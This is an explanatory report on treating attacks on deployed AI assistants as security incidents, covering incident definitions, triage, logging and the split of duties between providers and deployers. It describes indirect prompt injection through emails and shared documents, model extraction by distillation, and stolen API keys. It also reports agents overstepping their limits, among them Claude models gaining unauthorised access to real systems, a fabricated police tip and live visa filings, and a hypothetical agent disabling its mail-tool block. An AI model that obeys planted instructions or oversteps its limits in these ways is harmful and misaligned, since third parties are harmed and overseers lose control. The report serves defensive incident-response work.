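# How prompt injection, model extraction and API abuse are handled as security incidents

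## Security incidents, incident response and deployed AI systems

Incident response is how an organisation detects an attack on its computer systems or misuse of them, finds out what happened, limits the damage, restores service and tells the people affected. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes widely used security guidelines, issued its first document on the subject in 1991, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop.

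Systems built on large language models, which generate text from the text they receive, now search company files, answer customers and send email. Attackers can plant instructions in the material such a system reads, copy its abilities by querying it in bulk, or use it through stolen or fraudulent accounts. Incident responders handle these attacks largely with concepts and procedures developed for servers, networks and stolen passwords.

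### Incidents and vulnerabilities

Security teams protect three properties of information and the systems that hold it. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see the information. An attacker who obtains administrator credentials at a software hosting company puts all its customers' data at risk. Integrity means nobody has altered data or software without authority. An attacker violates it by tampering with a vendor's product before the vendor ships it. Availability means legitimate users can reach the system when they need it. A flood of connection requests from a network of hijacked machines can block their access. These examples are adapted from Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3), the current edition of NIST's incident response guide.

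A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, while an incident is an event that actually or imminently harms security. Suppose a company's email assistant will forward messages if an incoming email contains an instruction to do so. The assistant has this vulnerability from the day it goes live, and the company needs to fix it. Once an outsider sends such an email, the company may have an incident, and must also find out which messages were forwarded and whose they were. An incident can also occur without a software flaw, for example when a thief uses a password that an employee left in a public file.

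Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts. Their definition of an incident uses the wording of a 2014 federal statute and has two branches. The first covers occurrences that actually or imminently jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority. The second covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. The second branch matters for AI services because a customer can violate an acceptable use policy without touching anyone's data. There is still dispute over which AI events should count as security incidents.

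### The response cycle

Many playbooks, the written procedures for particular types of incident, still follow the four-phase cycle in the 2012 edition of NIST's incident-handling guide: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Improvements identified in the last phase fed back into preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that this cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow in scope, a separate team handled them, and recovery usually took a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

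The April 2025 edition therefore replaces the circular model with the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general scheme for managing security risk. Improvement applies to all six functions, although it is formally a category within one of them.

| Part of the 2025 cycle | What the organisation does | Where it sat in the 2012 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets strategy, expectations and policy for security risk | Preparation |
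| Identify | Works out what risks it currently has | Preparation |
| Protect | Puts safeguards in place | Preparation |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks | Detection and analysis |
| Respond | Acts on an incident it has detected | Containment, eradication and recovery |
| Recover | Restores the affected systems and operations | Containment, eradication and recovery |
| Improve (a category within Identify) | Collects lessons from all the functions and feeds them back | All four phases, and the whole of post-incident activity |

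The largest practical change is timing. A team following the old cycle could reasonably save its lessons for a meeting after recovery, but under the new one, an analyst who finds a planted instruction in a shared document tells the people who run the filters that day, during the investigation. The new edition also treats Govern, Identify and Protect as broad risk management that supports incident response but isn't part of it, which involves people who wouldn't have considered themselves responders.

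In SP 800-61r3, Nelson and colleagues leave out step-by-step instructions on the grounds that technical procedures change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for one static publication to hold them. Those steps have to come from playbooks. A four-phase playbook is still acceptable, since the new edition advises each organisation to use whichever model suits it best. US agencies themselves vary the scheme. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

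### The parts of a deployed assistant

An AI assistant that a company gives its staff for searching files and handling mail usually involves two organisations. The provider runs the model, and the deployer builds it into a product or into its own work. This division matters in an incident because each sees only part of what happened.

The model is the component that turns input text into output text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Most deployers never have a copy of the weights. Their software sends text to the provider through an application programming interface (API), a channel that programs use to exchange requests and answers, and identifies the paying account with a secret string called an API key.

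Before employees use the assistant, the deployer writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should behave. The software places the system prompt before all other text. The model's context is all the text it receives for one request, which normally includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new question.

Most workplace assistants also need facts that the model never learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a store of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the context. If someone asks about a company's first-quarter income, the passages might come from its results announcement. Some assistants also have a memory, made up of notes saved from earlier sessions that the software can insert into later ones.

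Tools let the system act. The model writes the name of a function and its inputs, such as a search term or an email recipient. The surrounding software, often called scaffolding, runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model then produces its next output. A system that works in this loop is an agent. By the end of a task, its context may hold text from the deployer, the employee, several colleagues, a web page and a stranger who sent an email.

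A language model receives instructions and untrusted text through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the flaw behind many security weaknesses in language model applications and compares it to SQL injection, an attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program inserts a visitor's text into a database command, and a visitor who types part of a command can change what the command does. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but language models have no equally reliable safeguard. Developers wrap untrusted text in tags, train models to give some sources more authority than others, and filter for injected instructions. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that such measures do not give full protection, and that designers may do better to assume that injection will happen wherever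 a model processes untrusted text.

### Prompt injection, model extraction and API abuse

NIST's taxonomy is its reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, and a new edition is under way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) came out as a draft on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. It builds on the earlier series and still arranges attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) described the draft's focus as attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and pointed to a new index of attacks on agents. SI stands for super intelligence, the term US agency documents used in autumn 2026 where earlier ones said AI. The March 2025 edition remains the finished version until NIST settles the new text, so the definitions of prompt injection and model extraction below rest on it.

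Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model treats text as an instruction that its operator or user did not intend. Vassilev and colleagues define it as exploiting the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden, belongs to the same family of attacks by users and need not expose anyone else's data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in an email, web page or document that the system will later read, and the victim is often the user. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, allowed indirect prompt injection. These attacks can compromise confidentiality, integrity and availability. Researchers have shown injected text causing a model to forward private email, give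 a false summary of a source, or carry out a pointless task before answering. The attacker must be able to change something the system will read, so the list of people who could write to the document or send to the mailbox gives investigators an early lead.

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it, rather than by stealing the files that hold its weights. Vassilev and colleagues define it more narrowly, as extracting details of the architecture and parameters. Known results of that kind are partial. Researchers recovered simple models from online services years ago, but later work showed that exact extraction is impossible in general and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive. Against commercial language models, a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered one layer of the network, up to symmetries, and its previously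 undisclosed width. A competitor seldom needs the exact parameters, because it can get much of a model's behaviour by training its own model on the other's answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models, but disputes arise when someone distils a competitor's model against its terms. Limiting queries and checking for suspicious ones make extraction harder, but a well-resourced attacker can get round both measures.

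API abuse is the use of a model's programming interface with stolen keys, through fraudulent accounts or in breach of its terms. The 2025 glossary has no entry for it. The nearest term is misuse enablement, which means bypassing the technical restrictions an owner has placed on a system, but a thief with a working key may have no restrictions to bypass. The owner of a stolen key may receive a large bill, a provider may lose capacity to accounts that will never pay, and third parties may be harmred by whatever the abuser does with the model. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) gives the example of a state that runs offensive cyber operations through multiple accounts at one AI provider. API abuse can also be a means of model extraction, which requires many queries that an attacker may spread over fraudulent accounts.

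### Where ordinary incident response comes under strain

NIST has not yet decided how much of its guidance to change in response to these attacks. It convened the May 2026 workshop because, according to its event page, AI systems are becoming both targets and sources of risk and may call for new methods. Nelson asked the participants which actual incidents would justify new text in SP 800-61.

Much conventional detection works by matching inputs against known threats, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a hostile server. Prompt injections are hard to match because they can be ordinary sentences, which an attacker can reword without limit, translate or hide in a part of a document that people do not see. Defenders use other language models to judge whether a text is hostile, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool those models too, and that the models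 may fail on the same inputs as the one they guard. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. Responders should therefore expect to revise their filters for as long as the system runs.

Replaying an attack is also less informative than it is with most software. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text, and the software usually chooses among them partly at random, so the same input can give different outputs. If a planted instruction works one time in ten and each replay is independent, the chance that ten replays will all be harmless is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. It takes 29 replays to bring that chance below 5 per cent, so two or three harmless replays are weak evidence that a repair has worked.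 The replay may also use different input, because the software assembles the context afresh for each question and the documents it draws on may have changed.

Attacks on deployed AI systems often involve no break-in, so they may leave none of the traces responders usually look for, such as malicious software or a login from an unexpected place. In an indirect prompt injection, the assistant may open a file it has permission to open and send a message it has permission to send, and the access log will show only authorised actions by an authorised account. Bulk extraction can consist entirely of valid requests from paying customers. The evidence that distinguishes an attack from normal use is the text that went into the model or a pattern across thousands of requests, and the deployer may hold one while the provider holds the other. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November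 notice on the findings from May, lists as future work an update to SP 800-61, evidence collection and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

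## Deciding what kind of incident it is

When someone reports that an email assistant has sent a message nobody asked for, the responder has to decide whether this is a security incident and whose procedure applies. The cause could be a hidden instruction in a web page, a user's own prompt, someone using a stolen key, or an agent acting without instructions. In many companies a different team handles each of these, but the access log may look the same for all four. US agencies use three definitions of an incident, which differ on what counts as one.

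### Three definitions

The oldest definition of an incident covered here dates from 2014. It comes from the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security, and NIST's response guide borrows it. Its security branch covers danger to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and its policy branch covers violations of law or of security and acceptable use policies.

In AI cases, the statute's word "imminently" covers an attack that a filter stopped at the last step. "Without lawful authority" excludes an administrator who deletes old records as part of the job. The statute's definition of confidentiality expressly includes protecting proprietary information, so trade secrets count as well as customer records. The statute governs federal agencies, but private companies can encounter the same wording in NIST's guide or in a government contract, since the Department of Homeland Security's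 procurement rules repeat it.

For attacks on AI, Raunak and Cihon proposed a working definition taken from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between the US government and industry. It keeps the security branch but drops the policy branch, so a customer can break every rule a provider has set without causing an incident, as long as the three security properties hold. The definition covers the AI system, any other system that it enables or creates, and information stored on any of these. A deployer therefore doesn't have to argue about whether an agent's memory, or a program the agent wrote, counts as an information system.

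In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA defined a separate kind of incident, the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed those limits, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation running the agent.

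In the document's first footnote, the agencies count actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The same goes for a model that someone has deliberately backdoored, meaning built to misbehave on a hidden signal. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, contrasts a jailbreak, in which someone is trying to make the system misbehave, with a control incident, in which nobody told it to do what it did.

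The word "primary" allows for mixed cases. Suppose hidden text tells an agent to forward one email, and the agent finds its mail tool blocked and disables the block. The attacker asked for the email but not for this sabotage, and the footnote gives no rule for such a case. It is safer to open a cybersecurity incident and also record the sabotage as a possible control incident.

A second footnote explains that the categories can overlap, because a control incident is defined by its source, the AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's server without being told to causes both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it should have left alone may cause only a control incident.

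Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four events in which Claude models, which Anthropic develops, gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. These were clearly cybersecurity incidents for the owners of those systems. It is less clear whether they were also control incidents, because the models were carrying out a test the operator had set, though the operator had never meant to include those systems.

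The definitions also differ on close calls. An attack that nearly succeeds can be a full incident under the statute and the JCDC wording, because both include imminent danger. NIST, NSA and CISA have a separate category, the control near-miss, for an occurrence that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Hoefer argues for collecting near-misses because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, beyond the one failure that an accident shows.

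### Attacks on AI and harm from AI

At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two broad categories of incident. "AI under attack" covers cases in which an adversary compromises an AI system's security. Examples include prompt injection, model theft, poisoned training data and break-ins at the cloud services a model runs on. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from the use or failure of AI when nobody has compromised its security. Examples include help with a bioweapon, hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact) and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions.

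At the event, NIST held separate breakout sessions for attacks on AI and for AI misuse and malfunction. Raunak and Cihon also announced a workstream for each category. The first will update cybersecurity response practices, and the second will write recommendations, particularly for cases where national security or public safety is at stake.

Copying a model is hard to classify under this scheme. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack on AI, but they list a threat actor who uses distillation to train an uncensored model as misuse, because theft harms the model's owner while an uncensored model may harm the public. A provider that notices a customer collecting answers in bulk usually can't see what the customer is training, so it may learn which category applies only at the end of its investigation, or never. The working definition of misuse also requires that an AI system has already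 caused harm, and a distillation run in progress may not have caused any.

In November, NIST published IR 8621, the report on the workshop, in which more than 400 people took part. NIST's notice describes the second kind of harm as arising from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, and the added words cover agents that act without anyone's instruction. The notice also lists future work, which suggests what responders still lack. The list includes the planned update to SP 800-61, better evidence collection, clearer responsibilities, monitoring, ways to share incident information, and possible new resources to help model developers prepare. The notice sets no dates, so organisations have to choose their own categories for now.

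The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, offers a finer set. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) has five domains for responders to use when they classify an event:

| CoSAI domain | Examples that bear on this subject |
|---|---|
| Data | Leakage of sensitive data |
| Model | Model theft and extraction |
| Deployment | Direct and indirect prompt injection, jailbreaks, agents taking unexpected actions |
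| Infrastructure | Unauthorised access, API abuse |
| User interaction | Phishing messages and malicious code written with AI |

These domains help responders choose a playbook, but they don't separate incidents by cause. The deployment domain groups together an outsider's planted text, a user's jailbreak and an agent acting unprompted. Its entry for model theft describes copying weights and architecture, but the example is someone replicating a chatbot's behaviour.

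The framework's executive summary has a different list, with four groups and no entry for prompt injection or API abuse. The nearest match for an injection is "adversarial evasion", which is listed under performance failures, alongside gradual loss of accuracy. The five-domain list is better for security work, because a company that built its ticket form from the summary could send a data leak caused by an injection to the people who measure model quality.

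### Six cases

The table below applies the three definitions to six events. The verdicts are unofficial interpretations of the wording, and the last column lists a suggested lead for each event.

| Event | Statute | JCDC definition | Control incident | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak yields only offensive text | Yes, if a policy forbids it | No | No | Provider's or deployer's abuse team |
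| Hidden text in a web page makes an agent send mail | Yes | Yes | No | Deployer's security team |
| A rival trains on outputs it paid for | Yes, if a policy forbids it | Doubtful | No | Provider's abuse team and lawyers |
| A thief uses a stolen API key | Yes | Usually | No | Key owner's security team, with the provider |
| An agent files a false police tip unprompted | Arguable | Doubtful | Probably | Operator of the agent |
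| An employee pastes secrets into a chatbot | Usually | Doubtful | No | Employer's security or privacy team |

Under the statute's policy branch, a jailbreak that produces offensive text is an incident whenever an acceptable use policy bans such text. Read literally, that would mean a popular chatbot has incidents constantly. The JCDC wording excludes the case unless getting past a safeguard counts as damage to the system's integrity. That reading is strained if integrity has its statutory meaning, protection against improper modification or destruction of information, because the jailbreak alone alters nothing stored. An abuse team can log the event and apply the usage rules. It should call in security if the same prompt might work on a version of the system that holds private data or has tools. Government reporting may be broader. Hoefer describes the White House's Super Intelligence Force,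 a task force set up in autumn 2026, as looking at jailbreaks along with breaches and hacks.

If hidden text on a web page made the agent send the email, this is a cybersecurity incident even if the email contained nothing private, because an outsider has shown that they can direct the agent. The cause is hard to prove. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, warns that it is challenging to work out an AI system's underlying behaviour from what people can observe. An unrequested email looks the same whether or not hidden text on a web page caused it, so investigators can conclude that the agent acted uninstructed only after they have checked what it read. Until then it makes sense to assume an injection, so that someone looks for the planted text and for other agents that may have read it.

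**The paying rival.** The definitions help least in this case. The rival was allowed to see every answer it received but not to train on them. That looks like a breach of terms, which the policy branch covers if the ban appears in an acceptable use policy, but perhaps not if it appears only in a commercial contract. A provider could argue that bulk collection exposes proprietary information about the model, but the JCDC wording protects information stored on the system, and each answer was a service the rival had bought. The provider's lawyers need to be involved from the start. Security staff still need to investigate, because the accounts may be fraudulent and the collection may be far larger than the first account suggests.

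The ordinary procedure for stolen credentials works well for a stolen API key, and nobody needs to understand language models to begin it. The owner revokes the key, finds out how it leaked and checks what else the thief could access. The JCDC definition applies if the thief can read stored conversations or use up capacity that the owner needs. It fits less well if the thief merely runs up a bill on a system that works as designed. CoSAI's entry for API abuse is little help with theft, since its example is someone overloading a translation service. The owner and the provider may each need to open an incident, because the owner has lost a credential and the provider has an unknown person using its model, possibly to attack others.

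Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of behaviour the company had found. One such form belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to write that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

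The model's action was arguably uninstructed, because the control-incident definition includes implicit limits, and few operators would think they had to write down that an agent must not invent a witness account. On a strict reading, though, the model was doing roughly what it had been asked to do. Anthropic's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but not from filling in and sending forms. There is also doubt about whether the incident was "significant", since the tip had little effect. The agencies give no threshold, although they say an event can count without affecting an outside party.

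Hoefer discusses an easier case from the same Anthropic report, in which a model crossed an explicit boundary in its task. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but when that copy failed to load, it found the live version and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Both cases are hard to classify under the other definitions. Nobody had compromised the AI system, so the JCDC wording hardly applies. The statute might apply if a fabricated tip counts as improper modification of police information or as a breach of law.

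An employee who pastes confidential information into a chatbot may have caused an incident even though nobody attacked the chatbot and it worked normally. Whether they have depends mostly on the employer's rules and its contract with the provider. Pasting a customer list into an approved service may be permitted, but pasting it into a personal account probably violates policy and takes the data out of the employer's control. The first step depends on what the employee pasted. The security team should replace a password or key at once. For personal data or a trade secret, the employer needs to find out whether the provider keeps the text, who can read it and whether it will be used for training. In its advice on forensics, CoSAI calls for tracking user input that enters training datasets.

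### Triage

Triage means deciding how urgent an incident is and whom to call. In CoSAI's sequence, the responder first confirms that the event is a security incident, classifies it and finds the affected components. The responder then estimates the scope, the users and data affected, and the effect on the business, and assigns a priority. For a deployed assistant, much of that estimate depends on what data it could reach, what actions it could take, how many users were exposed and whether the attack is still running.

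To determine what data was at risk, responders should start with everything the assistant's account could open and narrow that down as they read the logs. An assistant working through an employee's account can probably reach whatever the employee can, including old mail and long-forgotten shared folders, so much more may have been at risk than the one document that appeared in a suspicious answer.

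The assistant's list of tools shows what it could do. If it can only reply to the user, it may mislead that person. If it has a mail tool, it can send data out of the company. If it can also run code or approve payments, it may do damage that nobody can reverse, so the team should contact the owners of the systems those tools act on before finishing the logs.

The number of people exposed depends on where the attacker's text is. A single email may affect one mailbox, while a passage in a shared document store can reach every employee whose question retrieves it. Early counts can be too low. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts from its security tests, found three of the four break-ins but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which an initial filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review.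 The search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Most deployers will have far less to search, but they should also mark a first count as provisional.

An attack may continue after the visible symptom has stopped. The API key used in the attack may still work, the web page containing the injected instructions may still be online, or a planted instruction may have been copied into the assistant's memory. If so, responders stop the attack before they measure the damage.

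Two incidents can share a label and need very different responses. For example, the same hidden instruction might reach two assistants. One summarises public web pages for a single analyst and has no tools that act on other systems. The other reads and sends mail for 400 employees, and the instruction is in a document they all use. Both are indirect prompt injections, but the first can wait until morning, while the second justifies waking people up.

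A CVSS score rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, but it doesn't record what happened in a particular organisation, so it can't determine what kind of incident occurred. Control incidents have no common severity scale yet. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set their own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and they leave shared scoring to future work. Legal duties to report have separate thresholds, so an incident given low priority in triage may still have to be reported.

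### When the label is wrong

Suppose an attacker plants a document containing malicious instructions in a shared store, and on Monday an employee notices that the assistant, having read it, has sent a strange message. The help desk records the message as a hallucination and passes the ticket to the model quality team, which tries the employee's question twice, gets normal answers and closes the ticket. These steps would be reasonable for a malfunction, but they leave the document in the store, and another employee's assistant retrieves it on Thursday. By the time security hears of the problem, the logs from Monday may be gone.

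The opposite mistake also wastes time. If nobody told an agent to do what it did and the team calls it an attack, investigators will look for planted text that doesn't exist while the same agent keeps running elsewhere with the same instructions. A finance department that treats charges on a stolen key as a billing dispute may spend a week asking for a refund while the key still works. Calling the theft an "AI incident" can be just as bad if the ticket then waits for a model specialist.

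In the Philadelphia case, the tip was correctly labelled as spam, but the label gave the police no reason to ask who was filling in their forms. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the department nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Hoefer treats the episode as having at least three separate clocks, which matters when judging the response because faster classification could have shortened only the last nine days. Anthropic would have had to notice what its model was doing sooner to shorten the first 72.

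Responders can limit the damage from a wrong label by making the first one provisional and by recording who directed the action separately from what it put at risk. The options for who directed it should include "nobody" and "unknown". A ticket should allow more than one category, so that a security team and a model team can work on it together. Some steps don't depend on the category. For example, if an assistant is sending mail that nobody requested, the responder can suspend its mail tool before anyone knows why.

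## Preparing logs, roles and controls before an attack

A responder can suspend an assistant's mail tool within minutes only if someone has already built a way to disable it and decided who may do so. Organizations also need to set up logging in advance, because investigators cannot recover a prompt that the software did not record.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) covers much of this preparation for chat assistants, retrieval systems and agents. It is meant to supplement general guides such as SP 800-61r3.

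### The inventory

The framework calls for a complete inventory of models in production, with each model's owner, data, risks and importance. For incident response, a list of assistants and agents is more useful, because two assistants can use the same model but have very different access.

An entry for a sales team's email assistant might record that the assistant uses a particular provider's model through its own API key, reads employees' mail and the shared contracts folder, keeps notes between sessions, and can search, draft and send. The entry would name the manager who owns the assistant and the engineer who can turn off its mail tool. It would also list who can add files to the contracts folder, because any of them could plant instructions there.

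Assistants that nobody registered are hard to find. ISACA polled people working in IT audit, governance, security and privacy for its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Ninety per cent believed that employees in their organisation were using AI, but only 38 per cent reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* advises customers to send network traffic logs to their security monitoring system, where the logs can reveal unapproved AI services. Expense claims and software bills may reveal others.

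Gaps in the inventory lead to gaps in the logs. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) sets out the White House budget office's new logging rules for US civilian agencies. Agencies must reach the "Advanced" level within 320 days of CISA publishing its accompanying guidance. At that level, the inventory must include at least 90 per cent of a system's assets, and the agency must have usable logs for at least 90 per cent of the assets in the inventory. An agency could meet both requirements with logs for only 81 per cent of the system's assets. The rules count hardware and software, so an agent that an employee has built inside an approved product may not count as an asset.

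### What to log

The framework lists twelve fields as a starting point. Eight of them do most of the work after an attack:

| Field | Question it answers | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | In what order did things happen? | Clocks disagree between systems |
| Identity | Which person or machine account acted? | Many employees share one service account |
| Prompt text | What did the model receive? | The log holds only the user's own message |
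| Output text | What did the model write, and did it include private data? | The log holds only what appeared on screen |
| Model name and version | Which model was it, and what else uses it? | Nobody recorded the system prompt's version |
| Retrieved documents | Where could planted text have come from, and what did the assistant read? | Someone has since edited or deleted the document |
| Tool calls | What did the assistant do, and to whom did it send data? | The log omits whether the action succeeded |
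| Session identifier | Which records belong together? | Another system uses a different identifier |

Suppose a mail filter flags an email in which the AI sales assistant sent a price list to an unknown address. The investigator starts with the tool call, which gives the recipient and the session identifier. The investigator then uses the identifier to find the employee's request, a harmless question about delivery dates, and the four documents the assistant retrieved to answer it. One of them contains an instruction to send out the price list, so the investigator can search for other sessions that retrieved the same document. If the logs had contained only the employee's question and the assistant's answer, the email would have looked like a malfunction.

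The prompt field causes the most trouble in practice. CoSAI defines it as the raw input sent to the model, so deployers should log the whole context, because a log of user messages alone omits the planted text in an indirect prompt injection.

Raw outputs need the same care. They are the text as the model produced it, before the software filters it, formats it or turns it into an action. The framework advises keeping them because a replay may give a different answer. A replay can show that an attack is possible, but it can't establish what the assistant sent on the day, which the company has to know before it can tell customers whether their data left its systems. A summary of the output isn't enough either. CISA published its Logging Reference Architecture in August 2026 to help agencies follow Vought's rules. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* describes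 CISA's warning about log sources that are fully connected but useless in an incident because they arrive late, lack detail or contain only summaries.

The other four fields are token usage (the amount of text going in and out), response time, the model's confidence, and drift (gradual change in the model's inputs or outputs). They are better for raising alarms than for reconstructing a single leak, although token usage also helps reveal bulk copying.

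The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends logging some details that CoSAI's fields leave out, including whether a person approved each tool call, whether the call succeeded and how much data came back. It also recommends logging configuration changes, such as a new plugin or wider permissions. If someone widened the assistant's permissions on Tuesday, that may explain how it could open the payroll folder to answer a question on Wednesday.

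US government guidance has no equivalent list yet. Vought mentions AI only as a threat and as a way of analysing logs, and doesn't specify log fields for prompts or outputs. The rules do require logs that show who performed an operation, what data an incident affected and how the attacker got in. When an incident involves an assistant, an agency can hardly work out how the attacker got in without the prompt and the retrieved documents, so it needs to log much the same fields anyway.

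NIST's guidance is old or unfinished. In March 2026, its *Log Management* page listed a final guide from 2006 and a revision in draft since October 2023. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, organisations following the profile would determine what "new monitoring is needed to track actions taken by AI", which leaves the choice of log fields to them. NIST has also proposed sets of security controls for AI assistants, single agents and groups of agents.

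### Privacy, retention and storage

A complete prompt log contains copies of the emails, contracts and personnel files that the assistant read, without the permissions that protected the originals. An intruder who can open the log can read this material without attacking the assistant. The Isle of Man centre suggests that organisations that find full prompts too sensitive to store should keep a redacted version, or a hash with details such as the time, user and model.

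A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. An investigator can use it to check whether a stored prompt is identical to a known text, but can't read the prompt from it. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and the full context differs for almost every request, so a hash of the whole prompt will rarely match anything. Hashing each retrieved document separately is more useful because investigators can then find one hostile file across thousands of sessions.

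Redaction masks names, account numbers and passwords, but after a leak the company needs to know whose details got out. As a compromise, it can replace each name with a consistent code and store the key to the codes elsewhere under tighter access, or encrypt the full text and delete it sooner than the rest of the log. Privacy staff should help choose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, so the company has to write down that purpose and how long it will keep the data before collection starts.

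Vought's memorandum requires US civilian agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. Analysts can use searchable logs immediately, while retrievable logs may first need to be restored from an archive. The memorandum is inconsistent, because its maturity table requires only three months of searchable logs at the "Advanced" level and six months at the level above. Agencies should plan for six months, since that is the minimum stated in the text.

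Microsoft recommends keeping logs ready for analysis for 90 to 180 days. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, so even a 90-day limit can be tight, as it would have left 18 days to copy the evidence. A company that deleted prompts after 30 days would have had none left to examine.

Logging a chat assistant's full prompts takes little storage. If 400 employees each ask 30 questions a day, and each context runs to 20,000 tokens at about four characters per token, the prompts take up roughly one gigabyte a day. Agents need far more because the software sends the growing context to the model again at every step. A 200-step task whose context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens generates about 40 megabytes of prompts, and 1,000 such tasks a day would fill nearly 15 terabytes in a year. Recording only the text that each step adds cuts this to about a hundredth, but the log then also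 needs to show when the software shortened or rewrote the context.

The new federal rules replace a 2021 version that Vought withdrew, partly because most agencies could not feasibly keep or afford to keep so many logs without a clear use for them. Under CISA's guidance, as Help Net Security describes it, an organisation decides which records analysts need immediately, which can move to cheaper storage, and which it must protect from alteration because they may serve as evidence.

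Some providers offer zero retention, meaning they don't store prompts and outputs after returning an answer. This protects customers if someone breaks into the provider, but it makes the deployer's own log the only record of what the model received and wrote. That log won't contain requests made with a stolen API key, because the thief sends them straight to the provider, bypassing the deployer's software. There may then be no record of the prompts, and investigators have to work from whatever billing and connection records remain. A deployer that chooses zero retention should ask what the provider still keeps, and for how long.

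The log needs protection from the assistant, because an agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence, whether or not an attacker told it to. A planted instruction also stays in the log, where it may reach a second model that the security team uses to search the records. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools and suggests running these tools in an isolated environment. CISA's guidance treats AI findings as derived data and advises agencies to keep the findings linked to the original record.

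### Dividing the work with the provider

CoSAI's framework makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and safety training, the security of the servers it runs on, and standard guardrails. Deployers, which the framework calls consumers, control prompts and context, filter content within their application, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

A deployer can't handle the last of these duties alone. It can see which documents its assistant read and which emails the assistant sent, but only the provider can see a thief using the deployer's key from elsewhere, or one customer copying the model through many accounts. The provider, however, usually can't tell whether an email the assistant wrote was legitimate. The framework also counts agent developers as providers, so a company that builds its own agent on someone else's model has the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

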